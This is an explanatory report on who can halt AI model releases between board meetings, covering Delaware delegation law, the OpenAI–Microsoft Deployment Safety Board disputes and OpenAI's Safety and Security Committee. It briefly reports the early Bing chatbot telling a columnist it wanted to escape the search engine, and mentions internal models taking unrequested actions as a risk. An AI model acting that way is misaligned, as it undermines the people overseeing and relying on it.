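# Who can stop an AI release between board meetings: committees and officers with standing authority at AI companies

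## What it means to hold authority to stop an AI release

Standing authority to stop an AI release is an ongoing power, granted in advance, to delay or halt the launch of an AI model without waiting for the company's full board of directors to meet. Here, a model means the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot, and a release is when people outside the company can start using it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Officer on its staff.

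Most companies don't give a committee or officer special authority to stop a release. Executives decide when a product is ready, and the board, which hires and fires the chief executive, meets a few times a year. AI developers differ because they release new models every few weeks and also warn that some of those models could do serious harm, for instance by helping people break into computer systems. A question about danger can therefore come up between board meetings, after a launch date has been set.

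### How a board hands over its powers

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's corporate statute applies to them. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places a corporation's business under the direction of its board. Executives run the company day to day, but their authority comes from the directors, who could in principle decide on every launch themselves. The same rules apply by default to nonprofit corporations without shareholders, though a nonprofit's charter can change them.

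Under section 141(c), a board can let a committee of one or more directors use all of the board's powers to manage the business, to the extent that a board resolution or the bylaws (the company's internal rulebook) provide. The committee cannot approve matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote, and it cannot change the bylaws. Neither of these narrow exceptions covers halting a product launch. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching commentary, describes this as power to delegate "almost all" of the board's authority.

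A committee's authority therefore depends largely on the wording of the board's resolution. One company's safety committee might hold the board's full power to block a launch, while another with the same name might only have a duty to read reports. But only directors can sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers under section 141(c), so a group of staff experts, however senior, does not qualify.

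A board can also give a job to an officer. Section 142 of the Delaware Code leaves officers' titles and duties to the bylaws or a board resolution, and does not require a company to have a president or treasurer. *Delaware does and doesn't define officer*, a post on a corporate law blog, points out that a company can choose even its top officer's title. An officer for responsible scaling therefore has no powers by virtue of the title, and the company's own documents have to spell out what the officer can stop.

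None of this creates a power that the board lacked. A board can hold a special meeting between its regular ones. The statute's sections on boards and officers do not set how often directors meet. Companies usually set that in their bylaws, along with who may call a special meeting. Directors can join by phone as long as all participants can hear one another. They can also act without a meeting by giving written consent, including by email.

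Written consent requires every director to agree, so one hesitant director can block a motion to halt a launch. At a meeting of a nine-member board, by contrast, the default quorum is five and a majority of those present decides, so three votes can be enough.

Delegation lets a company act faster and gives the decision to people who pay closer attention to the subject. A committee of four needs only three people on a call, and those three have probably read the test results for the previous model. Before a full board can act, somebody has to notice that the matter is serious and call a meeting, and then most of the directors have to learn the subject from scratch.

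### How long a question waits

Suppose a board meets every 13 weeks and a worrying test result is equally likely to arrive on any day in between. The result could wait anywhere from a day to 13 weeks for the next meeting, and the average wait is half the gap, or 6.5 weeks. Uneven gaps make the average wait longer. If they alternate between 8 and 18 weeks, the board still meets four times a year, but the average wait rises to about 7.5 weeks because the result is more likely to arrive during a long gap.

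The wait for the next board meeting has to be compared with the time left before launch. If the result comes in two weeks before the planned date, the chance that a regular quarterly meeting falls in that window is 2 in 13, or about 15 percent.

OpenAI released new models every few weeks in the autumn of 2026. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*) and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). OpenAI's developer changelog lists GPT-6.1 Terra under October 26, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI had also planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October,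 but by September 29 it had confirmed that it was dropping the plan (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*).

That makes five release dates in 75 days. The longest gap between consecutive dates was 27 days, less than the 6.5 weeks a question would wait on average for the imaginary board. If that board had met on September 1 and held its next regular meeting on December 1, all five releases and the dropped launch would have fallen between the two meetings.

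Not all of these releases would have needed a board's time, but someone has to decide which ones do. Franzen describes GPT-6 Sol and Luna as less powerful than Astra, and a cheaper, weaker model may raise few questions that the stronger one didn't.

### Approval, objection and advice

People often describe a committee or an officer as having a "veto" over releases, a word that covers at least two different powers. Under an approval right, a release may not go ahead until the holder approves it. Under a power to object, the release goes ahead unless the holder objects. People sometimes also use the word for an advisory role, which is not a veto. An adviser can expect the company to consult them and can recommend a course, but cannot bind whoever makes the decision.

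Approval and objection give the same result when the holder is well informed and answers on time, but they differ when something goes wrong. A hypothetical developer plans to launch a model, Heron, at noon on a Thursday. On Monday, an internal test shows that Heron is far better than its predecessor at breaking into computer networks. The company has one safety reviewer, and the chief executive wants to launch.

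| The reviewer's power | Says no on Wednesday | Never answers | Says no on Friday | Never hears of Monday's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval right | No launch | No launch | No launch; Thursday passed without a yes | Probably says yes, and Heron launches |
| Power to object | No launch | Heron launches | Heron has been out for a day | Heron launches |
| Advisory role | The chief executive decides | Heron launches, unless the chief executive chooses to wait | Heron has been out for a day | Heron launches |

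An approval right holds up well against silence and lateness, but much less well when the reviewer lacks information. If the launch team requests approval and leaves out Monday's result, the reviewer will probably give it in good faith, and Heron will be released with a safety approval. But the team does have to ask, so the reviewer can ask questions and refuse to sign until they are answered. Under a power to object, by contrast, a launch team in a hurry does best to send little information late.

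If a reviewer objects after release, a company that runs the model on its own computers can still switch it off, provided the reviewer's authority covers withdrawing a model as well as launching one. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, people will already have downloaded copies that the company cannot recall.

Under Delaware's default rule, a committee of four needs three members present for a quorum, so two absences prevent it from making any decision. A launch that needs the committee's approval then has to wait, while one that the committee can only object to goes ahead.

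Approval rights also tend to annoy the people waiting for an answer, since each day of delay means lost sales. An obvious remedy is a deadline after which silence counts as consent. This may be sensible management, but it turns the approval right into a power to object, and the company can make the change in a procedural note that few outsiders would ever read.

### What the holder judges against

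The larger developers have published policies that partly settle whether a capability such as Heron's skill at breaking into networks is a reason to stop, so the decision doesn't rest entirely on a reviewer's personal judgment. Such a policy, called a frontier safety framework, sets out which model capabilities are dangerous and what must be in place before development or release continues. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

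The frameworks differ in detail but work in roughly the same way. The company picks areas in which a model could cause severe harm, typically biological weapons and cyberattacks, and often AI research, where a capable model could speed up the building of its successors. For each area, the company describes one or more thresholds, levels of ability at which the danger becomes serious. Staff test new models against these thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company must have certain protections working, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights, before going further.

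Reaching a threshold does not by itself stop a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra even though it was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). A framework sets conditions, and somebody then has to judge whether the company has met them, including whether the filters are good enough and whether the tests brought out everything the model can do. Competent people can disagree about the same results, so it matters a great deal who has the authority to decide.

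A framework is also the company's own policy, so the company can rewrite it. A reviewer whose approval is required under strict rules has less power to stop a release if the chief executive can loosen those rules the week before a launch.

### Four things a company can stop

"Stopping a release" suggests a single switch. In practice a model passes through several stages, and a company can intervene at each.

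Delaying a public release is the last and most visible step. A softer option is to restrict access, letting some customers use the model while others wait. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which went to customers in its Daybreak program before broad availability, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If a rule requires approval before "release", a staged launch like this one raises the question of whether the rule covers the first group of customers or only the general public. If a company adopts the second reading, outside businesses can be using the model before it reaches the reviewer.

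Neither step affects how the company uses the model internally. Developers commonly use a new model for their own coding and research before any customer sees it. If the worry is that the model takes actions nobody asked for, an internal copy with access to the company's systems is already a risk. Holding back the public launch does not reduce that risk, so someone would have to stop internal use.

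Pausing training intervenes earlier still, while the model is being produced. It is the only one of the four that prevents a more capable system from being created. It is probably also the hardest to order, because a large training run ties up a lot of expensive hardware and the evidence of danger is often thinner at that stage. Someone with authority only over public release can act only after the company has trained the model and, in many cases, used it for weeks.

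### Six questions to ask of every case

Titles and press releases do not settle how much any of these arrangements amounts to. Six questions get further.

1. Who appoints the holder, and who can remove them? A chief executive can usually dismiss an employee, including one whose job is to say no. A chief executive cannot dismiss a director, since Delaware law generally leaves that to the shareholders. The board can, however, change who sits on its committees.

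2. What does the power cover? Public release only, or the other three steps as well? It also matters whether an upgrade or a cheaper version of an approved model needs a new decision.

3. What happens if the holder says nothing? This is the quickest way to tell an approval right from a power to object, whatever the company calls it.

4. What information reaches the holder, and from whom? Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. Few people would serve on boards without some such rule. But it means that a committee can see only what the launch team chose to prepare, approve a dangerous model, and have done nothing wrong in law.

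5. Who can overrule the holder? *Understanding Executive Committees in Delaware Corporations*, a guide from a company that sells incorporation services, notes that the full board can overrule its executive committee. The same presumably goes for a safety committee, unless the company's founding documents provide otherwise. With an officer, the chief executive may be able to do it alone. Rewriting the framework can have the same effect without anyone overruling anybody.

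6. What does the record of use show? A documented refusal that held is the best evidence that a power is real, particularly if the chief executive wanted to launch. An empty record is much harder to read. It may mean that no dangerous model ever came up for decision, or that staff fixed the problems beforehand because they expected a no. It may also mean that the holder would never have said no to anything.

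## The joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board and the launches it did not approve

The earliest well-documented power to hold back AI releases belonged to the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review models before their public release. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, supplied the computers on which OpenAI developed its models, and built those models into its own products, so a new model could reach the public first through either company. Much of what outsiders know about the DSB comes from disputes over launches it had not approved.

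### How the board worked

Microsoft described the DSB in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The companies had established its processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment called for them. They had agreed on capability thresholds, and reaching one triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". "Downstream deployment" presumably covers building an OpenAI model into a product such as Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

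For each review, staff prepared detailed files on the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Where appropriate, the files included results from outside evaluators and from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The review also examined what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that several models had gone through the process, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Microsoft then did its own review of the model as part of a finished product.

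The DSB was a joint body of the two companies, not a board of directors or a committee of one. Microsoft's description omits who its members were, how they voted, and what happened if the companies disagreed. The last omission matters because neither company could give the other orders. OpenAI could presumably refuse to hand over a model, but once Microsoft had a copy, the DSB depended on Microsoft's cooperation.

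Microsoft's paper refers to "review" and does not explicitly say that a launch needed the DSB's approval. But people at both companies described the DSB as an approving body, and later argued about whether it had given approval. On that evidence, it had a right of approval, at least by custom.

### The Bing test in India

In November 2022 Microsoft was publicly testing a Bing chatbot in India under the code name Sidney, and some users were complaining about its behavior, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Few people elsewhere noticed until February 2023, when Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users. The chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft soon capped conversations at five turns.

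Reporters then found the Indian complaints and asked Microsoft about them. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may well be true of 2020, but it does not show which model Indian users were talking to two years later.

The claim that Microsoft had skipped the DSB became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo described the episode to the New York Times. Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. Some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing in India contained GPT-4, months before GPT-4's release, and Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first. By this account, the DSB found out from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely. He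 also said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

The mention of a predecessor is odd because, only months earlier, Microsoft had told the British government that the DSB's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them. Both statements could be true if the body had changed its name or form. But then it is unclear which body Microsoft should have asked in November 2022, and a company in a hurry can exploit that kind of uncertainty.

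Microsoft's denial was effective at first. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times report, that it rested on what some employees believed, and that Microsoft rejected it. The newsletter also suggested that the evidence was thin because confidentiality agreements kept OpenAI's staff from saying more.

Kokotajlo was right about the model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an April 2026 article that retells a magazine investigation, says Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. It adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If so, some people at OpenAI knew about the plan in advance, although Kokotajlo says the DSB learned of it afterwards. Perhaps those who gave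 the advice never passed it on to the DSB. Either way, Microsoft seems to have treated OpenAI's view as advice it was free to ignore.

Something similar may have happened a few months later. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting its unreleased model into Bing before the main launch, and that Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft says, however, that this time it had an approval.

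OpenAI's directors did not hear about the Indian test from their chief executive, Sam Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, lists this among the reasons they came to distrust him. It is not clear exactly when they learned of the test, but it was before they fired Altman in November 2023, because TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists it among the red flags that led to the firing. The public did not learn of the test until June 2024.

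### Three features and GPT-4 Turbo

Two further disputes concern what Altman told colleagues about the DSB. In the winter of 2022, around the time of the Indian test, he told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher who sat on OpenAI's board, later learned that the DSB had approved only one, according to the summary of Hagey's excerpt.

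It is unclear what happened to the other two. The DSB may have rejected them, which would be a rare sign of it holding something back. Or they may not have been submitted yet, and Altman was describing an expected approval. Either way, the directors were in a poor position because they relied on the chief executive to tell them what the safety reviewers had decided.

The second dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. It came up in the spring of 2026, when a jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman, OpenAI and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* reported on the recorded deposition of Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the events. She testified that Altman had told her, falsely, that OpenAI's legal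 department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo and had wrongly cited the legal department, according to a trial report on SarkariForms.

Accounts differ on what happened next. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom. According to TokenFeed, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure that the model went through the DSB anyway. TokenFeed mixes news with sarcastic commentary and is not a strong source, but it was retelling sworn testimony from someone who was there, whereas Molo was arguing a client's case. If TokenFeed's account is accurate, the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, but only because Murati doubted what Altman had said and checked.

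The testimony calls for some caution because it came from a lawsuit by Musk, who owned a rival AI company. OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the evidence of Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility under cross-examination. Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman and had their own decision to defend. Murati is harder to dismiss as an opponent because she backed Altman's return in 2023, fearing that the company would otherwise fall apart, as Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* noted.

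### Who decided whether the rule applied

The Indian test and GPT-4 Turbo both raised questions, at different stages of a launch, about what the DSB had to review. The first was whether a trial on real users in one country counted as a release or deployment, and the second was whether a new version of a reviewed model needed its own review. Reasonable people could disagree about both, but the DSB does not seem to have decided either. Microsoft's staff settled the first by starting the test. By Murati's account, OpenAI's chief executive tried to settle the second by citing a legal opinion that did not exist.

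If a launch needs a board's approval, it can't go ahead while the board is silent, but this protection is lost if the launch team can decide that no approval is needed. The DSB then had something closer to a power to object, which was weak because the board first had to find out that a launch was happening. In India, it found out from complaints about the chatbot's behavior, after the test had started.

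The companies could have closed much of this gap with little effort by sending every new model and every test on outside users to the DSB by default, and letting only the DSB grant exemptions. Murati would then have had no need to ask the lawyers, because they could not have exempted a launch.

There was a second gap above the DSB, because nobody seems to have had a duty to tell OpenAI's directors when a launch went ahead without approval. They had to rely on Altman, who had the least reason to tell them. The directors could have demanded an explanation from Microsoft, but only if they knew about the unapproved launch.

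The known harm was small. The Bing chatbot upset some users and embarrassed Microsoft, and nobody has linked the Indian test to anything worse. But judging whether the trial was harmless was the DSB's job, even if someone at either company might have thought a formal review excessive for a limited trial.

### The firing of Altman and the 2023 draft framework

The board removed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within days. The DSB episodes were part of the case against him, though probably not the largest part. The summary of Hagey's excerpt lists them alongside the directors' surprise at learning that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund. Bloomberg Government reported that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified that he had had concerns about Altman's leadership for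 about a year. The three enhancements and the Indian test gave the directors concrete examples of their wider complaint that they could not rely on what Altman told them.

Firing the chief executive was a very blunt response to a skipped safety review. It did not stop a release, and most of the directors lost their seats as a result.

In December 2023, a month after the firing, OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework with a more orderly procedure. A new staff body, the Safety Advisory Group, would review all safety reports and send them to management and the board at the same time. Management would make the decisions, and the board would hold "the right to reverse decisions" (quoted in ETV Bharat). The reversal right made headlines, including Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*.

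That right added little legally, since the board could already overrule OpenAI's executives. The directors would also get the safety reports directly, without waiting for the chief executive to describe them, which was the more useful change.

Such a rule would have made Altman's claim about the three enhancements much riskier, since the directors could have compared it with the reports. The rule would have helped less with GPT-4 Turbo, because staff who have been persuaded that a model needs no review may write no report for the board to read. It probably would not have helped with the Indian test, which Microsoft ran.

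The right to reverse was also weaker than the approval right that the DSB was supposed to have. It let directors object to a release, but customers would often have had the release already. In May 2024, OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee, which could follow releases more closely.

### Whether the joint board still exists

It is unclear whether the DSB still exists in 2026. When OpenAI (2025) described its oversight of safety decisions in February 2025, it pointed to two of its own bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, follows a model from research through internal use to public release and has no section on a joint board with Microsoft. The two companies may have quietly wound the DSB up, or it may still review the OpenAI models that go into Microsoft's products, with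 little public trace.

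## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: powers and independence

When OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the committee had no power to hold back a model. Its role was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, its first chair; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions the committee would be examining. Five senior employees also had seats, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Only directors can sit on a committee with board powers, so the SSC could hardly have been more than advisory.

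The board rebuilt the SSC after the review. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* named Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair of the SSC, now an independent oversight committee. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer listed as members. Company leaders would brief the SSC on the safety tests for major releases. The SSC would also oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

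"Along with the full board" could mean that the committee and the board can each delay a release, or that they can do so only together. On the second reading, the committee would have to wait for a board meeting before it could delay a release over a worrying test result. The board adopted the governing document in a unanimous written consent dated September 15, 2024, a day before the announcement. The consent would probably show which reading is right, but OpenAI has not published it.

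### What California and Delaware obtained

OpenAI's wish to restructure may be why the SSC's powers became more than an internal matter. In December 2024, the company proposed moving its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, alongside a separate charity. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, noted that the charity had no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

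Two state attorneys general were in a position to object. California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After both put pressure on OpenAI, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. They let the revised plan go ahead in October 2025 in return for commitments.

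Under that plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, describes the committee's powers in the most detail.

The agreement states that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the power to demand "mitigation measures", "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". This last phrase gives the SSC some protection against changes to the Preparedness Framework. If management loosened the thresholds a week before a launch, the model might pass under the new rules, but the SSC could still stop it.

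"Mitigation measures" is also a broad term, so the SSC could presumably ask for better filters, more testing or a smaller first group of customers, without having to choose between a full launch and none.

It is less clear whether the SSC can stop training or internal use. The phrase "up to and including" suggests that halting a release is the strongest measure it can take, and stopping a training run is arguably stronger. But another paragraph of the agreement gives the SSC oversight of model development as well as deployment. The SSC could cite that paragraph to claim a say over training, though its wording is general.

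### The mission-only rule

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation normally have to balance the stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to members of the SSC when they act in that role.

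So a director who voted against a delay because the company would lose a large contract would be breaking the charter. This would be hard to prove, since the director could always say the safety evidence looked good enough.

The agreement does not define a safety and security issue. A decision to launch in October rather than December could be a matter of safety, competition or both, and someone has to classify it before the rule has any effect. The joint board that OpenAI and Microsoft once ran had the same problem. The rule is written for directors and members of the SSC and does not mention officers, although under OpenAI's own procedures an officer makes the launch decision.

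### What the state gets to hear

The Foundation must give Bonta's office advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period. It does require at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the Group or a change to its mission. Changing the SSC's authority does not require the state's consent. Bonta could argue in court that weakening the SSC breaks OpenAI's promise that the committee "will continue to have" its powers, but he would have to bring the case.

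OpenAI does not have to tell the state when the SSC halts a release, or when the SSC considers halting one and decides against it. The agreement provides for regular meetings with senior executives of the Group and with the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, but not with the SSC.

Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

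### Can the committee act alone?

Delaware law would allow the SSC to halt a release without the full board, and the California agreement suggests that it can. The agreement gives the SSC this power without mentioning the full board, and the phrase "has and will continue to have" implies that OpenAI thought the SSC already held it, presumably under the 2024 consent. The Delaware Department of Justice likewise calls the SSC a "critical decision maker" with its own "power and authority". One Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), goes further and says the SSC makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a model.

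OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published six months before the agreement, suggests instead that the SSC looks into problems and the full board acts on them. Under the framework, the SSC can "review decisions" and require reports, while "the Board may reverse a decision". This may just be loose drafting, since a committee that uses delegated powers acts for the board.

The SSC can probably halt a release by its own vote, but the full Foundation board can probably reverse the halt afterwards. The California agreement does not forbid the board from overruling the SSC in a particular case or replacing its members. Narrowing the SSC's mandate would require only advance notice.

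The SSC's small size makes a quick halt easier. If the four directors named in 2024 still serve, the committee has had five members since the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. Under Delaware's default rules, three members make a quorum, and two of those three votes would be enough to order a halt. Anyone who wanted to reverse it would have to convene the full board and win a majority there, and the model would stay unreleased in the meantime.

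### From a test result to a launch

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model that turned out to be very good at breaking into computer networks, belonged to OpenAI. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out the steps Heron would go through before release.

The first step is to decide whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, some internal systems, major changes to how customers can use an existing model, and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides unclear cases. The old joint board does not seem to have had this power.

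Staff then run automated tests on Heron and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group judges whether Heron has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold. Before deciding, it can ask for slower, more thorough tests, such as attacks by human experts. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

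If Heron reaches High, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways Heron could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and the risk that remains. "Severe harm" here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend launching, ask for more evidence, or find the protections too weak and propose better ones. Under the framework, the group should keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

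The group reports its findings to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision. That person can accept the remaining risk, reject the group's advice or decide without waiting for it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a launch by failing to finish its work.

| Step | Who acts | Effect | The SSC's part under the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
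| Does the framework cover Heron? | Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases | Final | None mentioned |
| Has Heron reached a threshold? | Safety Advisory Group | Leads to a recommendation | None mentioned |
| Are the protections good enough? | Safety Advisory Group | Recommendation | None mentioned |
| Launch or wait? | Chief executive or designee | Final, unless the board reverses it | Can review the decision and demand reports |
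| Reverse the decision? | The board | Binding | Oversight on the board's behalf |

The framework never requires the SSC's approval. Heron would launch if the SSC said nothing, so under these rules the SSC and the board together have a power to object.

OpenAI also has a fast track for cases where a risk of severe harm develops quickly. Questions that cannot wait for the next board meeting would often qualify. The fast track runs through the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive, and its description does not mention the SSC.

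### Approval right or power to object

The California agreement appears to give the SSC more power. It commits the Foundation and the Group to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. This seems to mean that Heron could not launch until the SSC approved it, even if the SSC raised no objection.

But the agreement adds that this right is to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". The published account of that practice was the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides and the SSC may review the decision. "Effective" might therefore mean only that the SSC's view prevails if it chooses to intervene.

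Some evidence supports the stronger reading. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had at times delayed a model's release by asking for more data before its "final review". If a launch waits for that review, the review is something like an approval. But Kolter was describing a practice, which OpenAI could change more easily than a contract.

The contract would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not made it public. Bonta's office should have a copy, because the agreement requires OpenAI to promptly hand over the contract and any material amendment. The contract is between the Foundation and the Group, whose boards have nearly the same members, so mostly the same people would negotiate any amendment on both sides.

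### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document that applies to the same launches, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy new legal requirements, chiefly California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sorts models into three tiers of risk for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its tiers for loss of control over a model are still largely exploratory, and it has none yet for harmful manipulation.

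Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds protections that bring the risk down. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development and internal use. The framework does not specify who approves it. For details of launch decisions, it refers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides. OpenAI must write down why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where available and appropriate, on outside experts.

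The framework mentions the SSC in its section on changes to the framework. OpenAI's legal department runs the change process, and the company presents material changes to the SSC "for oversight" rather than for approval. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary have their own oversight role for European purposes.

Not For Private Gain (2026) called this framework a watered-down version of the older one. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking it, but it omits several of the older framework's promises. For instance, it does not require OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. The coalition worries that OpenAI will take promises less seriously when breaking them carries no legal penalty.

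That worry is reasonable, but the new framework is stricter in some respects. It counts a single incident as severe if it kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, while the older framework's threshold is thousands of casualties. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the older document "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

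### A framework overdue for revision

The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's former structure, with one board and no separate Foundation and Group. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level. OpenAI had not specified what protections a Critical model would need, and its rule was to halt further development of such a model until it did.

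On August 18, 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. The coalition Not For Private Gain said that OpenAI had not yet updated the framework with standards for such a model and was improvising protections it should have settled in advance, though it gave the company credit for recognizing the gap. At the end of September, OpenAI was also still working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

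It is unclear what say the SSC has in rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September 2024, OpenAI announced plans for a single safety framework that the SSC would approve. Under the 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive then decides. The SSC's contractual approval right might also cover a rewrite, since new safety thresholds are plainly a safety matter, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the contract.

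### Who sits on the committee

The Foundation's board chooses the SSC's members. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its directors also choose new directors. Altman left the SSC in 2024 but still sits on the boards of both the Foundation and the Group. He cannot remove an SSC member on his own, but he can vote on a removal as a Foundation director.

The two boards overlap heavily. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the Group's board. The California agreement bars the SSC's chair from the Group's board, but not its other members. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still on the SSC, three of its five members are also directors of the company it oversees.

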